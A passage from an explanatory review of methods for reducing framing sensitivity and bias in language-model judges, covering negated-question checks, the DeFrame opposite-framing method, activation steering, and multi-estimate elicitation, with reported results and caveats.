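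Averaging the two reported rates works less well for yes/no verdicts. The imaginary judge from earlier reported harm rates of 14.5 and 9.5 per cent for the same 1,000 responses, of which 100 were harmful. The average is 12 per cent, which is still too high. Comparing the verdicts item by item works better. The judge's two verdicts differ on 50 responses, which a person can review. Its verdicts on the other 950 are all correct, and 95 of those responses, or exactly 10 per cent, are harmful.

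A real judge will make some of the same errors under both questions. The method also depends on the judge understanding the negated question. A small model that overlooks the word "not" would contradict itself on nearly every item, and the reviewer would have to judge almost all of them.

### Showing the model the opposite framing

In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had the model answer a question, rewrite it in the opposite framing, write a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revise its first answer. This takes four calls per question. They tested the method on eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the evidence comes from BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes in which a brief scenario mentions two people and the question asks, for example, which of them is bad at something. They used only questions whose scenario doesn't give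 enough information to answer. On average, the method reduced the models' bias by 93 per cent and the difference in bias between positive and negative questions by 92 per cent.

Tests of the separate steps show that the opposite framing accounts for only part of the improvement. The table gives the gap between framings for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column comes from DoNotAnswer, which measures how often a model gives harmful answers to open questions.

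| Steps used | BBQ: disability | BBQ: gender | BBQ: race | DoNotAnswer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Revise the answer | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Write a guideline, then revise | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Add the opposite framing (full method) | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Just asking the model to revise its answer closed most of the gap on disability and race. Adding the opposite framing clearly helped on disability but made little difference elsewhere. The full method left more than half of the gap on gender and on DoNotAnswer.

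BBQ may also overstate how well the method would work for grading. The correct answer to every question in this test is "unknown", so a model that simply becomes more cautious will lose both its bias and its framing gap. A grader has to give a mark, so it can't close the gap by answering "unknown".

### Steering the model's internal state

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to make a model's decisions steadier by tying them to its values, without retraining it. They gave the model a standing instruction to look past urgency, vividness and emotional pull and rely on its core values. They then added to the model's internal state a direction taken from its own description of its values, and removed four directions along which urgent or vivid wording had moved that state.

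Three open models chose between two options in moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. The table shows how often a change of framing changed their decisions.

| Model | No correction | Told to be objective | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

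Telling models to be objective may have made their decisions close to arbitrary without making the models any more sensitive to framing. Two unrelated answers to a two-way choice would differ half the time, so arbitrary decisions could explain the results in the middle column that seem to count against the instruction.

The reductions in the last column are real, but their meaning is less clear. Without any correction, a plain paraphrase of the scenario changed 18 to 22 per cent of decisions, while value-laden wording changed 36 to 47 per cent. Vivid wording changed no more decisions than plain paraphrases did. The full method therefore probably makes the models more consistent in general as well as less sensitive to framing. Some framings also carry information. For example, one version of a scenario calls a post "harmful ideology" and another calls it a contested idea that opens a debate,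 and a sensible reader might well treat those posts differently.

Without the step that removes the four directions, the method also made Llama more sensitive to wording about short-term or long-term consequences, which changed its decisions 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 30.2 per cent with no correction. The tests covered decisions, not grades, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

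### Asking for several estimates at once

Averaging a person's two guesses at a number often gives a better estimate than either guess alone. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether a similar method works for models. Each model gave either one answer or five estimates with weights, which Jhang combined into a weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a single answer of 2 per cent for the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 per cent, with a weighted average of 1.925 per cent.

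Jhang registered 45 tests in advance, and 11 confirmed an effect. Some of the 45 measured the biases themselves, not the remedy of asking a model for five estimates. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had declared important, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened, it should have rated the event as almost certain, but asking for five estimates increased its average error by about 10 percentage points. On the same task, the remedy reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4 points.

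The method also made a framing effect worse. In a follow-up, the models solved probability problems that stated the same facts as either success rates or failure rates. Asking for weights along with the estimates widened the gap between the two framings by 3.88 points. Using those weights instead of a plain average of the same five estimates changed the gap by less than 0.1 points, so the widening came from the request for weights rather than the weighted averaging. Five estimates in one reply are a poor substitute for five separate runs, because the model's context includes the earlier estimates when it writes each new one, and all five respond to the same wording.

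Asking a model to work through the problem looks more promising than asking it for several estimates. In a pilot with GPT-4o-mini, the average error on short probability stories was 10.9 points. It rose to 19.3 when the model was asked for five estimates and fell to 6.4 when the model was told to focus explicitly on how the evidence should change the starting probability. The pilot used only four stories per condition, and their correct answers could be calculated, which is rarely true of an essay's mark or an election forecast.
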